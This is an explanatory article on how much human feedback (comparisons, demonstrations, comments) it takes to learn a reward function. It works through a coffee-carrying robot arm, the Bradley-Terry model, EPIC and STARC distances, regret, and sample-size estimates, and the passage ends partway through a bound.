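# How much human feedback it takes to learn a reward function

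## Rewards, feedback and what counts as one signal

A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, or to a whole piece of behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a high total reward. A video game has a built-in score, but a task like carrying a drink to somebody doesn't, and a formula that an engineer writes by hand often rewards behaviour nobody wanted. Reward learning instead estimates the reward function from human feedback, which can be demonstrations of the task, choices between two options, or comments in words. Each piece of feedback takes somebody's time, so anyone planning such a project needs to know how much feedback will bring the learned reward close to the true reward, which is the one assumed to lie behind the person's answers.

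The question grew out of work on demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They identified a difficulty that remains today, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng avoided this difficulty in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where they proved that a program can do about as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. Their example was highway driving, a task they could perform but whose reward they did not believe they could write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons instead. They showed people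 pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and trained a neural network on which clip each person preferred. The method taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which a person can recognise but could hardly demonstrate.

### A cup, a robot arm and three weights

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) used a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table while a person sits nearby. The person trades off the arm's speed, the height of the cup above the table and its distance from her. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a version of this task with eight features.

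At every moment the arm and its surroundings are in some state, the arm takes an action, and a new state follows. One run from start to goal is a trajectory. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour, and the simplest kind of reward function is a weighted sum of features:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × speed + w₂ × height + w₃ × distance

Learning the reward then means finding three numbers. Suppose the person's true weights are 1, −1 and 3, meaning she likes speed a little, dislikes height a little, and strongly wants hot coffee kept away from her. With invented feature values between 0 and 1, three possible paths would receive the following rewards.

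| Path | Speed | Height | Distance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Wide | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

When nobody can list the features that matter, as with a good backflip or a helpful answer, a neural network replaces the weighted sum. This network, called the reward model, turns raw observations and actions, or the text of a response, into a number. It may have billions of weights, compared with three in the cup example, and they don't correspond to named features.

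### What each kind of feedback reveals

The person watches the short path and the wide path and picks the wide one. The wide path has 0.5 more distance, 0.1 more height and 0.4 less speed, so if she never errs, her weights must satisfy 0.5w₃ + 0.1w₂ ≥ 0.4w₁. This rules out every set of weights that breaks the inequality. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a comparison geometrically, as a flat cut that removes half the space of possible rewards when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Only the first cut is sure to remove half. A later one may remove half of what remains, very little, or nothing.

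People do err, and they waver more when two options are close. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by pairs, puts this into a formula:

P(wide over short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(wide) − R(short))))

The reward gap here is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that she picks the wide path. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This correction lowers 73% to 71% and caps every probability at 95%.

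The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the answers. Comparisons can therefore determine the reward only up to a constant, as *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) points out. Her wavering is useful because how often she picks the wide path across similar pairs shows how much better it is. If she were perfectly consistent, her answers would reveal only which path is better. Wang and colleagues prove that with such noiseless answers, the best policy (the rule by which the robot picks its actions) can be impossible to identify.

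Now the person takes hold of the arm and guides it along the low path. In effect, she has preferred it to every other path she could have taken, so this one demonstration yields an inequality for each alternative. The inequality is 0.6w₃ ≥ 0.5w₁ + 0.1w₂ against the short path and 0.1w₃ ≥ 0.1w₁ + 0.2w₂ against the wide one, and there is another for each path the table leaves out.

People who give demonstrations are no more reliable than people who choose between options. The usual model treats them as noisily optimal, meaning that they take each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived this form in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and fitted it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. If the three paths in the table were the only ones, the person would take the low path 52% of the time, the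 wide one 35% and the short one 13%. A multiplier β on the reward sets how careful she is, and β = 3 raises the probability of the low path to 76%.

Another version applies the noise to each action rather than to the whole path. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two points. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability at every fork, so it gives one route 50% and the others 25% each. The same demonstration is therefore different evidence under the two models. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) both still use the action-by-action model.

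A comment is harder to place, because a sentence has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues solve this by treating every signal as a choice from a set. The learning method needs to know which options the person had, and which trajectories each option stands for (they call this link the grounding). In a comparison the options are the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration they are all the trajectories she could have produced. In text feedback they are all the comments she could have made, each standing for the trajectories that fit it. One formula then covers everything:

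P(choice) = exp(β × R(choice)) / sum over all options of exp(β × R(option))

With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With every trajectory as an option, it describes the noisy-optimal demonstrator. When the feedback is a comment, R is the average reward of the trajectories that fit the comment. Suppose a person could say either "Keep away from me", which fits the wide and low paths (average reward 2.8), or "Hurry up", which fits the short one (1.6). With β = 1, the formula gives her a 77% chance of saying "Keep away from me".

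So the comment is evidence that w₃ is large compared with w₁. It doesn't determine exactly how much speed to trade for distance, and it is little evidence about height. The comments she did not make are also evidence. A motionless arm in the far corner would keep away from her too, but if she had wanted that, she would have said "Stop". A comment can also express a preference about something that isn't in the list of features. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, one person does not want the coffee carried over a laptop, which a comment can state but no weighting of speed, height and distance can express.

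The scheme's weakness is that nobody observes the set of options a person was choosing from when she gave a demonstration or a comment. If a bowl kept her elbow from the low path, her demonstration of the wide path is no evidence against the low one, but the formula still counts it as evidence. Jeon and colleagues call implicit sets of options risky for this reason.

### From answers to an estimate

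Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed feedback most probable. For comparisons, these are the weights that maximize the sum of the log Bradley-Terry probabilities of the answers. Christiano and colleagues did the same with the parameters of a neural network. For demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues found that maximizing the likelihood means raising a feature's weight when the demonstrator's paths contain more of it than the model's paths do, and stopping when the two agree. The result is a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, and with little data the weights can come out too large. After one comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, because a larger gap in reward between the two options makes the observed choice more probable. A penalty on large weights limits this growth, and Christiano and colleagues tuned theirs on answers they had kept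 out of the training data.

A Bayesian posterior gives every candidate a probability. The method starts from a prior, multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of the observed answer under that candidate, and rescales. Suppose there are only two candidates, the cautious weights (1, −1, 3) and the hurried weights (3, −1, 1), at 50% each. The person picks the wide path over the short one, an answer with a 73% chance under the cautious weights and 31% under the hurried ones. The probability of the cautious weights rises to 70%, and a second answer with the same chances raises it to 85%. The same multiplication combines different kinds of signal, provided they are independent given the reward. No one can sum over all possible neural networks, so Baur and colleagues approximate the posterior by training a network that gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action.

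### Number, minutes and bits

The number of signals is easy to report but hard to compare across kinds of feedback. Larian and colleagues gave each kind the same budget of five queries in a small simulated environment. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, because each one imposes many inequalities and a comparison imposes only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, so no fixed number of comparisons is equivalent to one demonstration. It is also unclear how many signals one demonstration should count as. A ten-second demonstration may contain hundreds of actions, and the action-by-action model multiplies in a factor for each as if it were a new decision, when the person may have chosen a route once and then followed it.

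Minutes of human time are closer to what a project pays for than the number of answers is. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison, or 720 to 1,200 answers an hour without breaks. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so a design that needs fewer answers may not save time. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) reports that using comments instead of comparisons saved time in a study with real people.

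Bits measure how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the reward, and Jeon and colleagues propose using this quantity to decide which kind of feedback to request. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and it reaches that only when the answer is noiseless and both answers are equally likely beforehand. In the example of the cautious and hurried weights, noise reduces the average to 0.13 bits. A demonstration can carry far more information. If the arm chose among four directions at each of twenty steps, there would be about a trillion possible paths, and identifying one would take 40 bits, though much of that information would describe hand tremor and the layout of the table rather than the reward. When there are only two candidate rewards, no signal can carry more than one bit about them, because one bit is enough to tell them apart.

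None of the three measures fully accounts for text feedback, because it requires a system that already understands words. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* relies on a learned space that represents trajectories and comments together, and somebody had to supply the data for it. *Asking Smarter Questions* includes a prompt that has a language model mark each of the cup task's eight features as necessary or not, based on what a typical human would expect. Such knowledge also came from people, but a count of the user's answers doesn't include it.

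### People, programs and environment steps

A machine may need few human answers but an enormous amount of practice. Wang and colleagues call the number of interactions with the environment "sample complexity" and the number of queries to human evaluators "query complexity". In one driving game, Christiano and colleagues used roughly 1,300 answers and 4 million frames of play. Wang and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the number of queries depends on how complicated the reward is and does not grow with the amount of practice. "Sample-efficient" can refer to either count, so it helps to check which one a paper is using.

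It also matters whether a person or a program gave the feedback. Many experiments use a simulated labeller, a program that answers from a known reward, because only then can researchers measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Experiments on physical robots can also use simulated feedback. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a simulated human that knew the correct reward taught a real robot arm tasks that included carrying a cup upright. If a program draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry model, the learning method's assumption is true by construction, which is not the case when people answer.

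Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with those of a program that always picked the higher reward. On simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On Atari games, a set of human answers often did about as well as a set from the program that was 40% smaller. Human answers worked better than the program's on one walking robot, apparently because people had instructions to prefer an upright posture, which helped the robot learn. These ratios are rough because the human results come from a single run each and the program's are averages of three or five runs.

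## Decide what counts as close enough

In a simulation, the learned reward function can be compared with the true one, but subtracting one from the other is a poor way to do it. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any decisions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also points out that two reward functions can differ very little numerically and still rank policies in opposite orders, if both are close to zero everywhere and one is the negative of the other. A project therefore has to decide which differences matter before it can estimate how many feedback signals it needs.

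### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and so does adding a constant to the total reward of every trajectory. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, has the same property but is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for every move from s to s′:

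R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every move of delay.

Suppose the robot arm has to bring a cup from a shelf to a person's hand. It can go directly, over her laptop, for a reward of 6, or through a waypoint that avoids the laptop, for a reward of 10 on arrival. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for the shelf, 5 for the waypoint and 0 for the hand, where the run ends.

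| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf to waypoint | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Waypoint to hand | 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| Shelf to hand | 6 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 |
| Waypoint to shelf | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 | −3.2 |

Every run from the shelf loses exactly 2, the potential of the shelf, even though the two columns of rewards look unrelated. The total for the direct route falls from 6 to 4, and the total for the route through the waypoint falls from 9 to 7. An arm that visits the waypoint, returns to the shelf and then goes directly to the hand gets 2.86 instead of 4.86. The loss is always the same because a state's potential adds to the reward on arrival and subtracts the same amount on departure. The ranking of routes therefore doesn't change.

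Adding a constant to the reward for every move is riskier. If each move earned an extra 20, delivering the cup through the waypoint would be worth 47, but shuttling between the shelf and the waypoint forever would be worth 200, so the person would never get her coffee. The constant is harmless when all runs have the same length or never end. When runs never end, adding a constant is a case of shaping, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out.

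### What each kind of feedback leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves what an unlimited amount of each kind of feedback would determine about the reward function. The proofs assume that people answer exactly as the learning method's model of them predicts.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
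|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for moves no run can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | All of the above, positive scaling, and possibly more |
| Noisily optimal demonstrations | Any shaping; shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action; rewards for moves no run can reach |
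| Perfectly optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states the demonstrator visits, and almost any change elsewhere |

Comparisons of clips narrow down the reward the most because the list includes comparisons that nobody runs in practice, such as a single move against an empty clip. If both clips always have the same length, the comparisons can't detect a constant added to the reward for every move either. The result also assumes that the person's carefulness β is known. If it isn't, the scale of the rewards can't be determined either, because a careful person with small rewards gives the same answers as a careless person with large ones.

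Wang and colleagues proved that even error-free answers can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose each run ends in one of three outcomes, with true rewards 0, 1 and 3. A person who never errs would give the same answers if the third outcome were worth only 1.5. But that change would reduce the value of an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes from 1.5 to 0.75, making it worse than the middle outcome instead of better. Asking the person to compare gambles directly would settle which is better, and would leave only scaling, shaping and the unreachable moves undetermined.

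As an example of the entry about outcomes of an action, suppose a fast carry delivers the cup nine times in ten, for a reward of 10, and spills it otherwise, for −10. The average reward is 8, so a learned reward that gives 8 for either outcome predicts exactly the same demonstrations.

The catalogue doesn't include text feedback, but Jeon and colleagues' formula, which averages over the trajectories that fit a comment, gives part of the answer. The average for "Keep away from me" stays the same if the rewards of the wide path and the low path are swapped, so repeating this comment any number of times won't show which of the two paths she prefers.

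Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that, if the environment stays the same, every kind of feedback in the table except error-free comparisons provides enough information to compute a best policy. Problems arise when the data are finite or the environment changes.

### Angles and unseen comparisons

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the simplest measure of closeness is the angle between the true weights and the learned ones. Its cosine is the sum of the products of matching weights, divided by the product of the two weight vectors' lengths. Multiplying all the learned weights by the same positive number doesn't change the angle, so if the true weights are (1, −1, 3), learned weights of (2, −2, 6) are at an angle of zero to them.

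The angle doesn't depend on which behaviours are possible, so weights at a smaller angle to the true ones can lead to a worse choice. In the cup example, learned weights of (0, −1, 0), which only penalise height, are 72° away from the true ones but still give the highest reward to the low path, the best of the three. Weights of (2, 1, 3) are only 36° away, but the wide path gets the highest reward under them. The angle also has no meaning for the weights of a neural network.

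Accuracy on unseen comparisons works for any model and is one of the few measures that don't require the true reward. The project keeps some of the person's answers out of the training data and counts how many of them the learned reward predicts. A perfect score is usually impossible. If every pair had a reward gap of 1, even the true reward would predict only 73% of her answers. The count also gives a mistake about two nearly equal paths the same weight as a mistake about a disaster. Skalse and colleagues object in the STARC paper that a test set checks the reward only on the kind of behaviour it contains, but training a policy on the reward produces new behaviour.

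### EPIC and STARC distances

Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance to be zero for any two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling. The computation has four steps.

1. Choose a coverage distribution over moves, for example the moves that a robot makes when it acts at random. Choose distributions over states and over actions as well.
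2. Remove the shaping from each reward function by replacing R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn independently from the distributions in step 1, and E is the average over them.
3. Draw moves from the coverage distribution and compute the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards.
4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

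Raising the potential of the waypoint by 1 lowers the reward of every move out of it by 1. It also lowers the average reward for leaving the waypoint, which step 2 subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The term with s′ cancels the change for moves into the waypoint in the same way. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so scale doesn't affect the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. It equals the sine of half the angle whose cosine is ρ, so EPIC in effect measures the angle again, but between rewards for moves instead of between weights.

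One of their examples is a small grid with a cliff. Two reward functions lead to the same best route as long as every step succeeds, so watching the trained robot would reveal no difference. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27. If the robot can slip, only one of them makes a detour away from the edge the best route.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that the regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is large enough that, for every move, K times its probability under the coverage distribution is at least the frequency with which the best policy for either reward makes it. This bound is loose. On a grid of nine cells with four actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 9 × 9 × 4 = 324. If every reward is 1 or −1, no regret can exceed 2/(1 − γ), so with K at 324 the bound is uninformative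 unless the distance is below 0.0004. Computing the exact distance also requires the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025). In larger ones, the distance has to be estimated from samples.

Skalse and colleagues also object that EPIC's regret bound grows with the size of the rewards, rather than with the range of total rewards that different policies can earn. If the rewards are large but all policies earn nearly the same total, the bound can permit the worst regret possible. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), first removes shaping and shifts of reward between outcomes of an action from each reward function. It then divides each result by a measure of its size and takes the distance between the two. One way to do the first step is to replace R(s, a,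 s′) with the average over next states S′ of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where V(s) is the expected total reward from state s under some fixed policy.

In finite environments, a STARC distance provably bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, with regret measured as a share of the range of total rewards. Up to a constant factor, the worst-case regret is therefore small exactly when the distance is small. All distances with this property agree up to constant factors, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one. The drawback is that STARC, unlike EPIC, depends on how the environment works.

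In practice the gain is moderate. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC distance of the same form. Estimates in continuous environments are rough. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, whose real distance is zero, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates were in the right order, so they can rank two learned rewards, but a rule like "stop collecting feedback at 0.1" would not work there.

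Someone working with real people doesn't have the true reward to put into these formulas. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a proxy on a large set of human data and measuring other learned rewards against it. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward's distance to the proxy is within 0.05 of its distance to the true reward, but it is hard to know whether the proxy is that close.

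### Sets of rewards, and regret

Feedback leaves several rewards possible, so some theorists measure the distance between sets of rewards. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) calls a reward compatible if it would produce the person's preferences on every pair of trajectories. A limited list of questions leaves a larger set, made up of all rewards that fit the answers. The paper compares the two sets using the Hausdorff distance, which takes the reward in either set that lies farthest from the other set and counts its largest difference, on any single state and action, from the closest reward there. This standard is demanding because a state that the robot never visits can determine the distance.

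With error-free answers, the distance also may not shrink gradually as questions are added. Drago and colleagues prove that if one question is dropped from a list that is just sufficient, there is an environment where the distance jumps to the largest reward possible. The dropped question may have been the only one that settled the order of two neighbouring trajectories. The remaining answers can then fit both a reward that puts nearly everything on the first trajectory and one that puts nearly everything on the second. With Bradley-Terry answers, the error can shrink gradually because the frequency of each answer depends on the size of the gap in reward.

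Regret is closer to what matters in a project. It is the true total reward of the best policy minus that of the policy trained on the learned reward. For the cup, the weights that are 36° off have a regret of 0.4, because the arm takes the wide path (2.6) instead of the low one (3.0), and the weights that are 72° off have zero regret. Measuring regret means training a policy, which takes a lot of time and compute, and a poor result may come from failed training instead of a bad reward. A regret measurement also applies to only one environment. When the true reward is unknown, the closest substitute is to have people judge the trained policy's behaviour.

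### How a small average error becomes a large regret

Suppose 100 actions have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. The learned reward is exactly right for 99 of them but gives 2 to the action whose true reward is 0. The mean error is only 0.02. Only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs include the bad action, so the learned reward predicts 98% of error-free comparisons correctly. But an optimiser picks the action with the highest learned reward, which is the worst action. Its regret is 1, the maximum, while choosing at random would have earned a reward of 0.5 on average.

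The EPIC distance in this example is 0.32, which would serve as a warning. With 10,000 actions and one such mistake, the distance falls to about 0.03, because any kind of average dilutes a rare error. The regret is still 1, because optimisation still selects the wrongly scored action.

A low enough mean error does limit regret. If every action makes up at least a share p of the test data, regret is at most ε/p, where ε is the mean error. With 100 equally common actions, guaranteeing regret of at most 0.1 requires a mean error of 0.001, one-twentieth of the error in the example. But a robot has too many possible paths, and a chatbot too many possible responses, for each to make up a noticeable share of the data, so the guarantee is useless in those cases.

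Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, for tasks with finitely many states and actions. If the data cover every state and action, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions where a learned reward can stay within that error and still produce a policy with high regret. This can happen whenever the states and actions used by some bad policy make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error (as a fraction of the true reward's range). In the example, the bad action's share is 1% and the error is 2%. The paper finds similar problems when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, a common precaution with language models.

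Gleave and colleagues deliberately built such a failure in a simulated maze. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true one except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. When the coverage came from random movement, Mirage's EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 for a reward learned from a simulated labeller's comparisons. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, while those trained on the learned reward scored −5.6 and those trained on the true reward itself scored −5.2. When the coverage mixed random movement with an expert's runs, which got past the wall, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. An EPIC distance is only as reliable as the coverage used to compute it, so a report of a small one should say where the moves came from.

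### One task or everywhere

A project also has to decide in which situations the learned reward must be right. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach states A, B and C. The person prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot mistakenly learns that C is better than B. It still goes to A, so its regret is zero. If A is later blocked, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

Drago and colleagues argue for a reward that is accurate across all states and actions. Such a reward can be transferred to a different robot and still work after modest changes to the environment, and they expect it to be safer and easier to interpret. They concede that learning it tends to take more queries than learning one good policy. For example, if answers are error-free, 99 comparisons are enough to find the best of 100 options, but ranking all of them can take 525 or more, and the extra comparisons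 are wasted if the arm will only ever serve one table.

In their simulations of small random environments with rewards between 0 and 1, loosening the permitted error from 0.01 to 7.5 lowered the value of the resulting policy only from 3.576 to 3.572. But the number of queries came from a worst-case formula that called for more than necessary, so the actual errors were far smaller than the permitted ones. The simulations therefore don't show that a crude reward is good enough.

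The goal that needs less feedback is also harder to meet than it sounds. Drago and colleagues describe it as learning a reward that is accurate only where the optimal policy goes. That wasn't enough in the example with 100 actions, where the learned reward was exactly right about the best action but the optimiser still chose the worst. A reward for one task can be wrong about bad options, provided it doesn't score any of them above the best one. In the maze experiments, one method learned a reward from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. That policy scored −5.4, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward, in the same maze, scored −27.3. The learned reward was apparently reasonable along the first policy's path but misleading elsewhere.

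Some kinds of feedback may never make the learned reward accurate everywhere, no matter how much of it we collect. The learned reward that gave 8 for both delivering the cup and spilling it fits every demonstration by an arm that spills one time in ten. For an arm that spills half the time, the true average is 0, but the learned reward still gives 8. In their work on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the outcome of an action, demonstrations in one environment leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment works differently. Demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Comparisons of arbitrary clips avoid the problem for outcomes that are possible in the first environment, but somebody has to produce the clips, and the analysis by Drago and colleagues assumes that any trajectory can be constructed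 without effort.

Few projects need either extreme. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution of plausible moves rather than all conceivable ones, and it makes sense to restrict the goal in the same way. The cup project could list the changes under which the reward must still work, such as another table, a fuller cup or a blocked path, and set the largest regret it would accept for each.

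## Estimate how many comparisons are needed

Once a team has chosen its standard of closeness, it can estimate how many comparisons it needs to meet that standard. For a small task with 20 options, the estimates in this section range from 16 to about ten billion. They differ so much because some assume people never err, some assume a few weights determine the whole reward, and some come from proofs that must cover the worst case.

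### Answers that are never wrong

Suppose a robot has S states and A actions, and each of the SA state-action pairs has its own reward at each of the H steps in a run. The project aims to recover the preferences of a person who never errs. Drago and colleagues prove that it can need at least H × SA(SA − 1)/2 questions if it fixes them all in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers, this minimum falls to the order of H × SA × log₂(SA).

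With 20 combinations and a single step, a list of questions fixed in advance has to contain all 190 pairs, because any two combinations may turn out to be neighbours in the person's order, and only a direct question shows which of two neighbours is better. Someone who chooses questions along the way can skip most pairs, because if A beats B and B beats C, they don't need to ask about A and C. There are 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so the worst case takes at least 62 questions. Merge insertion, a sorting method from 1959, never needs more than 62.

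If the person could report the exact probability that she would pick one option over another, 19 questions would be enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability p corresponds to a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), and 19 gaps link 20 rewards. Drago and colleagues call this kind of feedback unrealistic and use it only as a step towards the noisy case.

These numbers grow in proportion to H. They are minimums, because ordering the combinations within each step doesn't settle whether a better first step makes up for a worse second one. The numbers also hold only if a run's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Otherwise, every possible run has to appear in at least one question, and with 20 combinations and five steps there are 3.2 million possible runs.

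The earlier result about dropped questions implies that a nearly complete list can be much worse than a complete one. If the only missing question is the one between the person's two favourite options, the error can still be nearly as large as the whole range of rewards, even with the other 189 answers.

This matters less if the project's only goal is good behaviour. The robot has already narrowed the best option down to two, and if those are almost equally good, picking the wrong one does little harm.

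### A few weights instead of a long list

A reward built on a few features needs far fewer questions, because most orders become impossible. If the reward of a cup-carrying path depends on three weights, each comparison of two paths splits the space of weights with a plane. The 190 planes for 20 paths divide the possible directions of the weight vector into at most 33,632 regions, one for each order that some set of weights can produce. The halving argument that gave 62 questions now gives 16.

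The saving grows with the number of paths. Ranking 1,000 unrelated paths takes at least 8,530 questions, but if three weights determine the ranking, the same argument gives a minimum of 38. Getting that low depends on choosing each question well. If the person could report exact probabilities, three suitable questions would determine the three weights, however many paths there were.

### The value of a noisy answer

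When people err, the frequency of their answers shows the size of the gap. Suppose n people with the same true reward answer the same question, and a share p of them picks the wide path. The estimated gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The standard error of the share, meaning the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in the share changes the estimated gap by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

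standard error of the gap = 1/√(n × p(1 − p))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, estimating the reward gap between two options with a standard error of 0.1 log-odds takes 400 answers if people split 50:50, about 1,100 if they split 90:10, and about 10,000 if they split 99:1. Pairs that split people almost evenly are therefore the most useful for measuring gaps. With a 99:1 pair, the estimate depends almost entirely on the count of the rare answers that go the other way.

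Drago and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a whole set of rewards. To get the best set of questions, they put the options in order and compare each one with the next. They admit that this is counterintuitive, since one would expect a clear preference to be more informative. They suggest it may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model.

There are good reasons for that suspicion. The advantage of near-ties depends on people following the formula when their answers are least deliberate. A share of 52% instead of 50% implies a gap of 0.08, but a slight habit of picking the clip on the left would produce the same share. This habit can reverse the apparent order in a near-tie, but not in a 90:10 pair. One person also can't give 400 independent answers to the same question, because she will remember her earlier ones.

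Near-ties are also a poor choice if only the order matters. When people prefer one option 90% of the time, a majority vote over three answers gives the right order 97% of the time. When the split is 55:45, a majority vote needs about 270 answers to be right 95% of the time.

### Ten features and 500 comparisons

With several features, no question has to be repeated, because each answer is evidence about all the weights. If x is the list of feature differences between two options and w is the list of true weights, the reward gap is w·x, the sum of each weight times its feature difference. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

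The maximum-likelihood estimate is more precise when the log-likelihood has a sharper peak. The sharpness in any direction u is the sum of p(1 − p)(u·x)² over all the comparisons, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of this sum. The sum grows in proportion to the number of comparisons n, so the standard error falls as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

For example, suppose there are ten features, the feature differences are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the true weight vector has length 1. The project collects 500 random comparisons.

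1. The reward gaps are also normally distributed with variance 1. The average of p(1 − p) over such gaps is 0.207, somewhat below the maximum of 0.25.
2. In any direction at right angles to the true weights, the sharpness is 500 × 0.207 ≈ 103, so the standard error is 1/√103 ≈ 0.098.
3. There are nine such directions, and their errors combine to √9 × 0.098 ≈ 0.295.
4. Since the true vector has length 1, the angle between the true and learned weights is about arctan(0.295), or 16°.
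5. Two weight vectors at an angle of θ degrees disagree about a share θ/180 of random pairs, which is 9% here.

With 2,000 comparisons, the angle is 8.4° and the share of misordered pairs is 4.7%, both about half as large. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, 500 comparisons take 25 to 42 minutes and 2,000 take up to 2.8 hours.

The same steps work for other numbers of features. For d features, the number of comparisons is about 4.84 × (d − 1)/tan²θ.

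| Features | 10% of pairs misordered | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 390 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 410 | 1,700 | 44,000 |
| 100 | 4,500 | 19,000 | 490,000 |

Most misordered pairs are near-ties, so the first column makes the learned weights look worse than they are. In the example with 500 comparisons, even the true weights predict only 67.5% of the person's answers, and the learned weights are less than one percentage point worse. If the robot uses the learned weights to pick the best of many random options, it gets 96% of the possible improvement over an average option. With 2,000 comparisons, it gets 99%. These percentages apply to options similar to those in the questions, and an optimiser that also searches options unlike those can do much worse.

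A person's ranking of options is easier to learn when her preferences are stronger. If the true weight vector had length 3 instead of 1, her answers would be more consistent. After 500 comparisons, the standard error in each direction would rise from 0.098 to 0.13, but because the vector would be three times as long, the angle between the estimated and true vectors would fall to 7.5°.

### What the proven bounds add

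The calculation above is an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of comparisons grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound that holds for any number. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

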